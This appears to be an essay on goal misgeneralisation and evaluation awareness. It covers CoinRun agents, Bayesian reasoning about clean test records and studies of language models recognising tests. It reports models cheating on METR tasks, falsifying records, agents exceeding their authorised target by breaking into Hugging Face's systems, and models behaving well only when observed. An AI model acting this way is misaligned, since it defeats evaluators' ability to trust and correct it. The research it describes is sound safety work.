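Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated ability from aim in an experiment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, to train agents on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. The game generates many different levels, so memorising a few sequences of moves doesn't work. During training, however, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

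The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new conditions but used them to pursue the wrong goal. If it had died or got stuck, that would have shown that its abilities had failed to generalise.

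"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. Further checks suggest that the agent had learned to go right. Its network includes a critic, which estimates how many points are still to come. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to that estimate. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

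A sceptic could say that this is only a shortcut, like the mark in the corner of North's X-rays, and that talk of goals adds nothing. Langosco and colleagues accept the resemblance, but they think the distinction matters because a competent system with the wrong aim can use its skill to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one causes.

Another objection is that the agent didn't understand its task, since it never learned that the coin mattered. This is fair if understanding a task includes knowing what it is for. CoinRun shows that a system can learn how a game works without learning what its developers wanted, but not that a system could know what they wanted and do something else, as the radiologist does.

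The fault was easy to repair. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A similar agent that learned to fetch cheese from the corner of a maze was harder to correct, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. In each case the researchers already knew which two goals the training had to distinguish.

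### Wrong aims in language models

*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a milder, early example from a test of Gopher, a language model DeepMind announced in 2021. The model had to work out arithmetic expressions and ask for the value of any unknown variable. When an expression contained no unknowns, it still asked a redundant question before answering. It had apparently learned to always ask something.

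Later results are more troubling. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside "emergent misalignment", in which extra training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model generalise much more broadly than the examples required and behave badly across many unrelated subjects.

Developers can also reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal.

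A system's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what it has learned. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two internal models of the world can both fit all of an agent's observed behaviour yet lead to opposite decisions after an intervention. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that two goals can also produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. So even someone who could read the agent's world model perfectly would also need to know its goal.

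### Three hundred clean tests

Estimating a system's reliability from its track record assumes that the tests represent later use. Classifier A cannot undermine that assumption by behaving differently in tests, because it cannot distinguish a test image from a patient's. A system that understands its own situation might be able to tell when it is being tested.

A system doesn't need much intelligence to behave well only when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars' laboratory results were excellent but were almost no guide to their emissions on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

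An invented example shows how this affects the evidence. A company has a new system that could be one of three kinds. A sound system never misbehaves. A careless system misbehaves in 1% of all cases. A test-sensitive system behaves perfectly in cases it classifies as tests and misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real use. It classifies 99% of ordinary tests correctly. Before testing, the company puts the probabilities of the three kinds at 80%, 10% and 10%, respectively. The system then passes 300 tests in a row.

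A careless system would manage this with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A test-sensitive system can fail only on a test it hasn't recognised, so its chance of failing any one test is 1% of 1%, and its chance of a clean run is 0.9999^300, or 97%. By Bayes' theorem, the company should multiply each starting probability by the chance of the observed result and divide by the total. For the test-sensitive system, this gives:

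(0.1 × 0.970) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 0.970) = 10.8%

The last column of this table repeats the calculation for tests so realistic that the system takes only 5% of them for tests.

| Kind of system | Before testing | After 300 clean ordinary tests | After 300 clean realistic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Test-sensitive | 10% | 10.8% | 0.7% |

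The ordinary tests nearly rule out carelessness, but they leave the company slightly more suspicious that the system is test-sensitive than it was at the start. The company would need about 28,600 ordinary tests to get as much evidence against test-sensitivity as 300 realistic tests provide, and no number would be enough if the system recognised every test.

### How well models recognise tests

The 99% and 5% in the example are close to real measurements. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's responses came from tests or ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. They seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

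*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Some of this apparent skill may come from the choice of transcripts. All the models that judged transcripts written by Claude rated them as more like real use than those written by other companies' models, so mixing transcripts from different models can distort the scores.

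Both studies measured whether a model, when asked, can recognise a test. The test-sensitive system in the example also acts on that recognition, and the evidence that models do this is mixed.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on a training run for the model o3 before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has an opportunity not to. During the run, the share of these tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests, as restated in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The 2026 update finds that more recent training runs also increased reasoning about grading and oversight.

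Reasoning about oversight doesn't always accompany good behaviour. In several test scenarios, the model reasoned about oversight more and more but misbehaved about as often as before. In another, where it had a motive to falsify records, later training cut this reasoning from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet say whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or still had other reasons and had merely stopped writing them down.

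Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Across all the tests, more awareness went with less deception, but there was no consistent relation within any single scenario. Because the overall pattern came from differences between scenarios, Apollo Research no longer treats it as clear evidence that awareness causes the good behaviour.

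Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being evaluated have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing remarks showing this awareness in the model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they appeared to be observed. The 10% starting probability in the example may therefore be too high for most of these models.

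The newest models give more reason for concern. In the summer of 2026, Apollo Research found explicit references to being in an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. The newsletter Transformer reports that such references were much more common with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, than with Sol, even though Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Astra were weak evidence about whether the model is safe.

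OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. A sound model and one that behaves well only in tests could both score 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

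### Cheating and the score

A system that understands a test can also exploit it. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task rules out. The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

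| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement, and each measures something slightly different. Someone who wants to know how often the model will deliver honest work should count cheating as failure. But this can understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks properly if it hadn't cheated. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

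These cases come closer than CoinRun to showing that a system can have understanding without having the intended aim. Exploiting a test often requires a good understanding of how it works, and some of the methods broke the task's rules. The cases still don't prove that the model understood what the testers wanted and disregarded it, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat.

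METR found the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR might worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Records from real use

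A defender of track records can fairly reply that the record should be collected where the system is used. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagens' high emissions by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. For language models, Williams and colleagues developed a similar method that can be used before release. They take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off before a reply, and have the new model write that reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

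They used the method to forecast how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming nothing would change, although it did better on the types that changed most. Used before the release of GPT-5.1, it would also have caught a new fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. For GPT-5.4, however, it forecast 1.7 cases of this fault per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2.

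Agents that edit files and run programs are harder to test this way, because their surroundings have to look real too. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of an agent's tools. Given enough information about the original task, it did this well enough that a model asked to pick the real run from a pair was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Simulations, like ordinary tests, can't reliably catch rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities that no earlier model had. Somebody also has to recognise misbehaviour when it occurs, and for deception this often means reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

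A good record in real use doesn't show that a system is trustworthy if it behaves well only when it thinks it is monitored. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would eventually be caught in use, because it misbehaves in ordinary cases. But one that misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is checking could pass every realistic test and keep a clean record for years, because the company can only count the cases it checks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* raises this possibility for future models but doesn't claim that any current model works this way. Monitoring more cases would not rule it out, even if they closely resembled ordinary use. A company that suspected it would need evidence about why the system behaves well, and the model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of that evidence.
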